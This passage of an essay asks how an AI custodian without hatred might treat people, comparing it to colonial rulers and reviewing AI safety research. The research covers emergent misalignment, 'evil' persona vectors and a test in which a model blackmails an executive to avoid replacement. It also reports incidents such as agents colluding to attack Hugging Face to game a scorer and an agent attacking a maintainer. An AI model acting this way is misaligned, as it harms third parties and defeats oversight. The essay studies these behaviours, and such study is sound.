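Colonial history also has examples of people who did harm while trying to help. The Franciscans in California cared about the souls of the people in their missions, who died in huge numbers. Australian officials took Aboriginal children from their families, often claiming that it was for the children's good. Many of these missionaries and officials were sincere. A settler who wanted only land might have shot the parents, but he would have had no interest in taking the children.

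A custodian that cared what people wanted could ask them, and stop when they objected. That seems a good reply, but it fails if the custodian cares instead about conserving the species or saving souls. A missionary, for example, could take objections as proof that his pupils needed more instruction. Tomasik also suggests that an AI with roughly human values might at least know to avoid the worst agonies, whereas an AI that only makes paperclips would have no inhibition about simulating tortured minds if the results were useful to it. He says it is not obvious which would cause more suffering overall.

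### Punishment as a calculation

Suppose a custodian wants to protect its power cables and expects people nearby to damage them five times next year, at a cost of 40 units each time. Punishing the culprits would prevent three of the five attacks and save 120 units. A calculating custodian would punish them if that cost less than 120 units, but an angry one might do so even if it cost 150, because it also wants them to suffer.

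The custodian could also prevent all five attacks, and save 200 units, by guarding or killing everybody. A weak custodian can't do either without a war, but a very powerful one can. The figures below are invented, but they show how the best choice changes with the custodian's power.

| Response | Losses prevented | Cost if weak | Net gain if weak | Cost if powerful | Net gain if powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
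| Punish the culprits | 120 | 50 | 70 | 10 | 110 |
| Make the cables too tough to damage | 200 | 400 | −200 | 20 | 180 |
| Confine everyone nearby | 200 | 300 | −100 | 15 | 185 |
| Kill everyone nearby | 200 | 250 | −50 | 5 | 195 |

Punishment works only on people who are free to misbehave again, so a custodian powerful enough to prevent misbehavior doesn't need it, even though it could punish more easily than a weak one. Much colonial cruelty came from governments that lacked this power. For Dyer, making an example of a crowd was an easy substitute for an army he didn't have.

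If the powerful custodian had no concern for the people and no use for their work, it would kill them, though killing nets only 10 units more than confinement and 15 more than tougher cables. If the same people did work worth 30 units a year, and confinement would lose half of it, killing would net 165, confinement 170 and tougher cables 180. The custodian would then choose tougher cables and leave them free. A small amount of concern would have the same effect as a small amount of useful work, which is Christiano's point.

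A custodian without hatred would also calculate how severe its punishments should be. A punishment deters someone if its severity multiplied by the chance of catching him exceeds what he hopes to gain. If a theft is worth 10 to the thief and the custodian catches one thief in a hundred, the penalty has to hurt him by more than 1,000. If it catches nine in ten, a penalty of 12 is enough. A kind ruler would spend more on detection to keep penalties mild, while an indifferent one would choose whichever approach cost less, which is sometimes rare but savage punishment. An AI would probably be good at detection, so even an indifferent one might use mild penalties, though not out of concern for its subjects.

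A calculating custodian would still give people one protection that an enraged settler did not, because it would usually keep its retaliation in some proportion to the offence. *Revenge and Retaliation* (2005) analyses how norms of retaliation affect aggressors who care only for themselves, and compares retaliation in proportion to the harm with retaliation of a fixed size. If the response is the same for every offence, someone who has committed a small one loses nothing by committing a large one. The settlers who killed seventeen people over some sheep at Scantlands Plains left the survivors with little reason to avoid more serious offences.

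### Vengeance as a commitment

So far anger looks like a mistake, because it makes the custodian pay 150 to save 120. Robert Frank, an American economist, thinks anger is useful in the long run. He opens *Passions Within Reason* (1988) with a massacre in the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys. Prospect describes the massacre as self-defeating, because the killers only brought revenge on themselves. According to Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank's explanation is that emotions act as commitment devices. Anger makes a person punish a cheat even when, thinking coolly, he would decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

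In one of Frank's examples, a thief wants a briefcase worth $200, and its owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. The thief can safely steal from an owner he knows will always follow his narrow interest, but he leaves the briefcase alone if he knows the owner has a temper, so the hot-tempered owner never loses the $300. The New York Review of Books takes from Frank the general lesson that calculating, selfish people would chronically do worse than emotional ones.

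Thomas Schelling had explained how such threats work in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book on bargaining and war. If carrying out a threat would hurt the person who made it, others have reason to doubt him, because he would do better to back down once they defied him. He can make them believe him by giving up his freedom to back down, like a general who burns the bridge behind his own army. Anger can also make a threat believable by making him unwilling to back down, and a reputation for anger can make it believable even if the reputation is false. *Emotions*, an online chapter, quotes Richard Nixon explaining his "Madman Theory", which was to make North Vietnam think he was capable of anything.

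An AI that could commit itself to punishment in some other way would not need anger. It might hand the punishment to a program it could not later switch off, with a specific culprit, a fixed penalty and an end date. Anger is much less precise. It made O'Dwyer hold a whole city responsible for five murders, and it made stockmen kill people who had nothing to do with a colonist's death.

But the commitment works only if people believe it. Frank thinks emotions are convincing partly because they are hard to fake. Most people can tell when a neighbour is furious, but very few could inspect an AI's program and confirm that it would carry out its threats. The AI might have to carry out a few in public before people took the rest seriously. Exemplary punishment could therefore return without anyone being angry, though the AI would have no reason to continue it once people believed the threats.

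### Status and its audiences

An agent can also seek status for practical reasons, in which case it matters whose opinion it needs. Trotha cared what the Kaiser thought, Temple what his superiors thought, and Dyer what the crowd in front of him thought.

While an AI still depends on its makers, it has a reason to seem kind, because their good opinion is very useful to it. That reason disappears once it has taken control. If no other AI can threaten it, it has only the people it governs left to impress, and their respect is useful only while they can obstruct it, which they could not do if it became powerful enough.

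*'It's Not About the Money. It's About Sending a Message!'* reports three studies of revenge, which suggest that many avengers mainly want to change what the wrongdoer believes. Dyer's crawling order was a message of this sort. An AI would gain nothing from such messages unless they changed what people did. If it only wanted to know where its subjects were, it could use cameras and would have no reason to march them to a roll-call as Johnson did.

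If several AIs had similar strength, each might want a reputation among the others for carrying out threats. People under a rival's protection would be an obvious target for an AI trying to build that reputation. This would endanger people in much the same way as Christiano's war between AIs, even if none of the AIs disliked humans.

### What else disappears with the malice

Pity is the most obvious loss. An AI could understand pain without minding it, as a competent torturer does. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the opposing belief, that a clever enough AI would come to share others' pain, among the common arguments for hurrying to build one.

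An AI without hatred might still never be satisfied. An avenger may be content once he has his revenge, and even a greedy man may retire once he is rich. But an AI that aimed to get as much of something as possible would never have enough. An AI with a limited aim might not stop either. If its aim was to make a million paperclips and it was 99.9 per cent sure it had done so, it could still use more resources to become a little surer, or to guard the pile. Its makers might be able to give it aims it would stop pursuing once it had met them, but a lack of hatred wouldn't ensure that.

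Shame may have helped make Milner admit privately that the camps were a fiasco, but on Häussler's account it also drove Trotha towards extermination. An AI incapable of shame could admit that a policy had failed and drop it at once, which few of the officials in this history managed. But it would do so only when the policy had failed by the AI's own standards, under which the deaths of its subjects might not count as failure.

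Rulers who want to dominate people need some of them alive. A governor's status depended on having subjects, and missionaries needed people to convert. The desire for subjects or converts kept people alive under some very bad governments. An indifferent AI would lack this desire, which is one of the few selfish reasons a ruler can have for keeping people who are of no practical use to him. I doubt that many of the AI's subjects would regret this if the alternative was a ruler who enjoyed their submission, but it is one reason the most hostile custodian might not cause the most deaths.

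### Suffering as a by-product

Survival can be worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor observe in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) that earlier writers feared an indifferent superintelligence mostly because it might cause extinction. They add that people might survive in conditions where most of them suffered enormously for most of their lives. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly complains in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) that discussion tends to focus on either extinction or utopia, as if survival guaranteed a good life.

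Writers on these risks often compare such a life to that of farmed animals. People kill more than 70 billion chickens a year without hating them, and most of these birds spend their short lives in crowded sheds. Hatcheries for laying hens also kill male chicks within a day or so of hatching, because they can't lay eggs.

A farmer's self-interest protects his hens only up to a point, even though sick hens lay badly. Suppose a shed holds 1,000 hens that each lay 300 eggs a year, for a total of 300,000. If the farmer adds 300 more, the crowding makes every hen less healthy and each lays only 270, but the shed now produces 351,000 eggs. If the extra 51,000 eggs are worth more than the extra hens and their feed, he gains by making all the hens worse off. A single hen's welfare matters to him only insofar as it affects the shed's output. The railway builders at Lüderitz viewed their prisoners in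 much the same way.

The comparison also suggests that being useful to an AI might be worse for people than being useless. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules at the end of the 1910s, but only about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced them. Chickens, which are still very useful to people, have multiplied. The horses may have been luckier than the chickens, because most of the decline came from breeding fewer of them. If an AI had some lasting use for human beings, it might breed large numbers of them and give them only what their work required.

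The analogy has limits. Unlike chickens, people can organise, bargain and commit sabotage, and a custodian that needed their skilled and willing work would have to treat them better than hens. Farmers also face laws and customers, some of which have improved the animals' conditions. The European Union, for example, banned the barest cages for laying hens. That pressure comes from people who give chickens a *w* slightly above zero, and an AI that had taken control would not have to answer to such people.

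### Character or incentives

David Althaus, who studies the risks that cruel people pose to the long-term future, thinks the character of rulers matters a great deal. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, which he wrote with Tobias Baumann, argues that Hitler, Stalin and Mao shared traits such as sadism and narcissism. A commenter on his later post about malevolence objected that ordinary people do most evil, through organisations that make it seem normal and protect those who take part. The commenter wrote that colonialism lasted for centuries and the good people in the dominant group didn't stop it, and expected that AIs that were no better than the average person would treat humans as powerful groups have usually treated weak ones.

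Althaus agreed with most of this but said individuals still made a difference. He contrasted Leopold II with milder colonial rulers such as William Bentinck, who as governor-general of India banned the burning of widows. The commenter objected that British settlers had largely cleared North America and Australia of their inhabitants, and that tens of millions of Indians had died in famines under British rule. He thought colonies ended when they stopped making economic sense.

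Leopold is a poor example for Althaus, since bonuses and quotas explain much of what Leopold's agents did. Across the Congo River, the French republic gave similar concessions to rubber companies, whose agents also took hostages and let them die. Bentinck's ban on widow-burning was humane, but the British earned nothing from the practice, and he acted once he was satisfied that a ban would not provoke a mutiny. It is hard to tell from such a case what he would have done if the ban had cost him revenue.

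Althaus could have chosen stronger cases, such as Estorff, who behaved very differently from Trotha and Deimling in much the same circumstances, or Wavell, who differed as much from Linlithgow. Althaus also suggested that the people who campaigned against slavery were, on average, more compassionate than its defenders. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire, it paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending. That payment is hard to explain if countries give up exploitation only when it stops being profitable.

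The commenter's claim that famines stopped instantly at independence also needs some correction, because major famines in India had already become rare after 1900, while the British still ruled. He mentioned the French war in Algeria to show how brutally colonisers held on. France kept fighting that war at great expense, which suggests it was motivated by pride or attachment as much as profit.

His argument is stronger on how exploitation starts and spreads. No change of governor would have stopped settlers from wanting land in Queensland, and Temple had the same character when he fed people in Bihar as when he cut rations in Madras. Character seems to have mattered most where an official had some discretion and his government had little to lose by showing mercy, as on Shark Island in 1907. There it could still affect whether thousands of people lived or died. Another reader proposed a compromise,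 in which a few malicious people begin an atrocity and average people join in when they see that nobody gets punished. The section chiefs on the Putumayo may fit this, although the company's pay system had attracted and rewarded them.

The commenter also argued that once AIs can use resources more efficiently than people can, selection will tend to favor AIs that take everything over those that leave something for humans. A slight kindness in one AI would then not last, however it arose. This would apply only if AIs compete for a long time. An AI that won quickly, or a group that could make binding agreements, could keep its preferences, and Christiano's calculation would apply again.

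A single leader's malice may also matter less than it seems when the leader has a doctrine. Elsewhere, Althaus finds that history's most destructive ideologies combined a division between a sacred "us" and an evil "them", which needs hostility, with absolute certainty and a willingness to use any means, which do not.

### Use and hostility

How an AI would treat the people it controlled depends largely on whether it had a use for them and whether it had hostile motives. Soares and Yudkowsky argue in *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that its use for them would not last, because humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". A newly powerful AI might depend on human engineers and miners for some years, then build machines to replace them. Its treatment of people could then change completely without any change in its feelings.

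Removing hostility improves the outcome in both rows of the table below. Useful people are still forced to work, but they are spared torture and humiliation that serve no purpose. If people are useless, no one would keep them alive in order to hurt them, and they are more likely to simply die. These outcomes are for an AI with no concern for people's welfare. Even slight concern could move people out of the bottom left cell, into comfort if it was the right kind of concern or into something much stranger if it was not.

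| | No hostile motives | Hostile motives |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI has a use for people** | It feeds and treats them as far as their work repays the cost, watches them closely and punishes to deter. It neglects or kills those who can't work. The nearest precedents are the rubber quotas and the poultry shed. | It exploits them in the same way and adds humiliation, revenge and torture, even where these reduce output. The nearest precedent is the Putumayo. |
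| **The AI has no use for people** | It kills them if they are in the way or might build a rival, and otherwise lets them die when it takes what they need. They survive only where removing them would cost more than leaving them alone. | It exterminates them as an end in itself, as Trotha tried to do, or keeps them alive to suffer or submit, possibly without limit. The second possibility is the worst in the table and the one with the fewest deaths. |

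## Tests and incidents: whether AI systems lack hostile motives

The argument about a custodian without hatred assumes that an AI would have no feelings about people. But the most capable AI systems today are large language models, which developers first train to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. This text includes revenge tragedies, racist pamphlets and millions of online quarrels. To predict it well, a model must learn what a vengeful person is likely to say and do next. Developers then train the model to act as a helpful assistant. Researchers have been testing how much hostility remains after this training and how easily it comes out.

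### Malicious answers after training on bad code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models, training them a little further on a narrow set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the examples as 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had security vulnerabilities. The fine-tuned models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including recommendations to enslave human beings. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

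Insecure code alone does not produce the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study, reports that in the original controls the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. Someone who quietly hands over dangerous code probably means harm, unlike a teacher who provides it on request. The models may have learned this difference and generalised from it.

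In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in four smaller models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and had another model grade the 240 answers. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on good advice gave at most one misaligned answer in 240. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates, from 27 to 35 per cent, after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

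These rates cover much more than hostility. Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, count an answer as misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control people, but also if it promotes anything illegal or unethical. When they asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice how to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. This is terrible advice, but it expresses no hatred. They asked for the model's view of humans in only three of their 44 test questions.

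Wang and colleagues also got the effect from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives only a score for each, with no malicious answers to copy. The researchers concluded that general malice must be easy for a model to find, perhaps because the model already has some representation of it. In their reasoning before answering, some models wrote about taking on a "bad boy persona". Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment, which looks more like a role the models had taken on than a settled wish to hurt people.

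One of their experiments is closer to how a developer might go wrong by accident. They rewarded a model for cheating on real coding tasks, and it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. It behaved more like the calculating agent in the theoretical argument than like a villain. This is a single result, though, and a careless developer could also miss bad advice in training data.

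It is also unclear whether the models turn into a villain at all. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart, in which case some of the malice would result from confusion. The study proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while preserving this ability, to see whether it still becomes malicious.

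### A direction for "evil"

Other researchers look for hostility inside the model. As a language model processes each word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have the model write as an evil character and then as a harmless one, average the activations in each case, and subtract one average from the other:

*v* = average activations when writing as evil − average activations when writing as harmless

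The result, *v*, is a direction in the model's internal space. Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes makes the text more malicious, and subtracting it makes the text less malicious. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers can use such directions to monitor a model as well as steer it.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when the evil direction forms in OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers had published many of its intermediate versions. They found the direction after 0.22 per cent of the initial training on text. It may have formed earlier, but their method works only once a model can write coherently. A direction for humour had barely emerged by the end of that training. They think the model learned evil so quickly because evil is simple and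 common online.

Training on people's preferences between answers weakened the evil trait, but the direction from that early version still worked on the finished assistant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise finds the relevant directions in models before any harmful fine-tuning. An assistant that never says anything cruel may therefore have learned a good deal about cruelty.

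Vetter and colleagues looked for narrower features and tested them by steering. Steering a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of the model's answers misaligned, far more than harmful fine-tuning had. Steering a feature in a smaller Google model produced the line "One world, one people, all worshipping me", a clear expression of status-seeking. Most of the features that worked related to pursuing power and control.

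To find out where these features came from, the researchers searched a million web documents for the passages that activated them most. They found many stories about villains and domination. Training the models directly on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. The form of the training examples therefore matters as well as their content.

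Two further studies looked at sadism. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers told Gemma 3 27B to play a sadist. It refused and recommended empathy, but after they steered its activations slightly, it accepted the role and wrote that "the screams are the best part". In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a user's prompt led an older Gemma model to act as a sadist and praise psychological torment. It gave a bland answer once researchers steered it back towards its usual role as an assistant.

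If one small adjustment can make a model sadistic and another can reverse the change, neither character is good evidence of the model's stable motives. These steering experiments show what a model can imitate. That is still worrying in a custodian, because a prisoner would suffer just as much from a machine that was only playing a torturer. The prisoner's safety would depend on which situations bring out the role and how long it lasts. Steering experiments can't show this, because the researchers bring out the role themselves.

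More capable models will probably contain such a direction too, if developers still train them on human writing first. A system that learned entirely by trial and error in a simulated world would have no villains to imitate. Current systems start from human text and then go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, which could weaken these characters or reward the model for acting like them.

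### Emotion-like representations

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions and identified the pattern of activations that went with each emotion. They claim that these patterns change the model's behavior, which makes the patterns relevant here even though the researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

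They tested this with a fictional company in which the model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that an early version of the model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs, although the released version rarely does so. Blackmail became more common when the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation and less common when they strengthened the one for calm.

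A moderate amount of anger led to more blackmail, which still served the model's plan. With a large amount, the model told the whole company about the affair and ruined its own plan, because it had nothing left to threaten him with. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Trotha's destruction of the labour force his own colony needed. But the researchers had supplied the anger, so the result doesn't show that a model would ever become that angry by itself.

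The anger pattern can become active without steering. In one example, a user wanted help getting young, poor people to spend more on a product, and the pattern grew stronger as the model recognised the harm. In a person, we would call this moral anger, the kind that Fiske and Rai argue motivates most violence. It is probably good in an assistant, whose strongest response is to refuse. A custodian with the same reaction would have the power to punish people and might think it was right to do so.

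In its normal role, the model does not seem attracted to hostility. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. The more strongly an activity triggered the pattern for "hostile", the less the model tended to prefer it (a correlation of −0.74). Some activities were plainly harmful, such as helping to defraud old people, so this may mostly reflect what its developers trained it to reject.

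The researchers also found no sign in the model's activations of a lasting mood that could sustain a desire for revenge. The emotion patterns follow whatever matters to the text the model is producing at that moment. However, a model can look back at an insult earlier in the same conversation, and an agent that keeps notes could carry a grievance over to the next one, so a system with a good memory could hold grudges without lasting moods.

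*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects more broadly that emotions in people and animals redirect their attention, change how fast they decide and reorganise what they want, whereas the patterns in Claude only adjust its output. If this is right, an angry model is less dangerous than an angry man, who may spend weeks looking for a chance to take revenge. The difference could shrink in agents that work on their own for days, because small changes in their output can add up to a different plan.

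### How training could produce spite

An AI could also become hostile without imitating anyone. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as wanting, at least in some conditions, to frustrate other people's preferences for its own sake. It focuses mainly on the effects of training, and one of its examples is competition between AIs.

Suppose two AIs play a game for points, and their developers reward each one for the margin by which it wins. An AI with *x* points whose rival has *y* gets a reward of *x* − *y*. It should then give up 4 points whenever this makes its rival lose 5, because the margin grows by one. Its *w*, the weight it gives to the other's welfare, is −1, compared with about −0.2 for the players who paid to destroy a stranger's money.

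People don't generally worry that a chess program with the same incentive hates its opponents, because it only plays chess. The danger is a general system that learns to want others to lose and still wants this outside the game. The report's remedies include not selecting AIs by how well they do relative to others.

An AI might also learn spite from people's preferences, or from misreading them. For example, people rating a model's stories might prefer the ones in which a bully gets what he deserves. If the model concluded that wrongdoers ought to suffer, it would have the retributive motive that an indifferent AI is supposed to lack. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants research into forms of punishment that let AIs deter others without reinforcing vengefulness. It also sees a risk in removing spite, because other AIs might offer worse deals to an AI they thought had none. It still thinks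 reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

All of this concerns what training could do, so it does not establish that any existing AI is spiteful. Games offer a more direct test. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the other player betrayed it once and then cooperated, GPT-4 betrayed them in every remaining round. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

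Selfishness would explain this behavior as well as a grudge would. Suppose that a round of mutual cooperation earns each player 8 points, and that betraying someone who cooperates earns 10. Against a partner who has gone back to cooperating, nine rounds of betrayal earn 90 points, while nine rounds of cooperation earn 72. A test can separate revenge from self-interest only if punishing leaves the punisher worse off, as it did in several of the human experiments.

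The ultimatum game meets that condition. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who rejects a low offer therefore gives up money to punish the proposer. But economists have written about such rejections for decades, and a language model was probably trained on much of that work. If it rejects a low offer, it may be repeating the usual result, and if it accepts, it may be repeating textbook advice for a rational player. A new game with unfamiliar rules would be better evidence, particularly if the model punished in the same way when the story and the stakes changed.

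There is some reason to expect more capable models to have stable preferences. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* summarises research in which language models' choices formed coherent systems of values, and larger models were more coherent. GPT-4's play is weak evidence of how a much more capable model would treat people in its power. But if the newsletter is right, such a model would be more likely to have real preferences, and any spite it had could be harder to dismiss as a passing role.

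### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of computer-security problems. Some of the problems were impossible to solve by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

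OpenAI let two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of what they did, including the reasoning they wrote for themselves. The investigators had an AI read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and list each agent's reasons, allowing for more than one.

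| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get at the program that would score its work, or learn about it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain resources that the agents could share | 66 |
| To see what it could find | 44 |
| Another agent had given it the job | 25 |
| To restart the software it was working on | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

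None of these reasons is hostile. The agents wanted a passing score and thought that Hugging Face might have something that would help them get it. This fits almost exactly Pinker's description of exploitation, in which someone goes after a thing he wants and a living being is in the way. The investigators did not have time to check the list closely, and the AI could have missed something, but it would have had to be very wrong to miss a common wish to hurt Hugging Face.

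The attack was also pointless. The agents had already worked out answers that would have passed, but they believed the scoring program would read their records and reject answers they had got by cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check. According to the theoretical argument, a calm agent estimates dangers accurately, but these agents did real damage because of a check they had imagined.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to join, another avoided anything that might shut down Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. But such scruples seldom changed what the agents did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting a human, and none did.

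The last reason in the table deserves more attention than its rank suggests. According to METR, agents often shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt, sometimes under pressure from other agents. An earlier section raised the possibility that an AI could be indifferent to everybody, unlike a colonial official who cared about his countrymen. These agents behaved more like the official, in that they were considerate towards one another and gave much less weight to the company they were attacking. A group of AIs that governed people in this way could treat them cruelly without hating them.

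Emotion-like causes are harder to rule out. In Anthropic's experiments, strengthening the desperation pattern made Claude cheat more on impossible coding tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. The agents at OpenAI also faced impossible tasks, and the investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Something similar to desperation might have driven the agents without showing in that reasoning. This would not be hostility, but it would make them less like a cool calculator than the table suggests.

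Agents have misbehaved in other cases too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents went against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. An agent could do any of these things simply to finish a task. These incidents are better evidence about future systems than the steering experiments are, because the agents came from leading developers and nobody had given them a villainous character. OpenAI describes the main model in the Hugging Face attack as "highly persistent", a quality that developers want and will probably keep training for.

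But finishing a task is a narrow test of character, and Hugging Face had given the agents little to resent beyond minor obstacles. The day before the attack, it turned some of them away as bots, and others got no answer when they asked for private data. A colonial official with a quota and no rebellion to deal with might also have seemed free of vengeance. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

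### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent offered a small change to speed up matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the program, closed the request because, as PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* explains, the project had reserved that job for human contributors. The agent then published a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

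PC Gamer wrote that the agent had "retaliated". According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent had looked into Shambaugh's background before attacking his character, and he believed it had acted without human direction. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical about such agents in general, pointing out that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, came from people pretending to be AIs. Even an agent that does write its own posts may be following its owner's instructions to be combative.

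If the agent did act alone, "retaliation" is a fair description of what it did, since it attacked a man because he had rejected its code. But that doesn't establish that its motive was revenge. It might have written the post to shame the project into accepting the code, although insulting volunteers rarely wins them over. It might also have been imitating people. Many programmers have written angry posts online after having their work rejected, and this one has the same tone, down to the phrase "Let that sink in".

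Repeating the episode would help to tell these explanations apart. Researchers could give the same agent many rejections, some from people who could still change their minds and some from people who had already left the project. An agent that wanted its code accepted should leave the second group alone. One that was imitating angry programmers might stop in a less familiar setting. If the agent kept attacking people in every setting, even though this hurt its other work and gained it nothing, it would be reasonable to say that it wanted revenge.

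Shambaugh had to read the post whichever explanation was true, and people in AI custody would be much worse off than he was if the AI imitated human beings in this way. In much of what people have written about rebellions, the rulers take revenge. An AI that had learned from this writing might imitate those rulers after an act of sabotage, even if its developers had never given it any reason to hate people.
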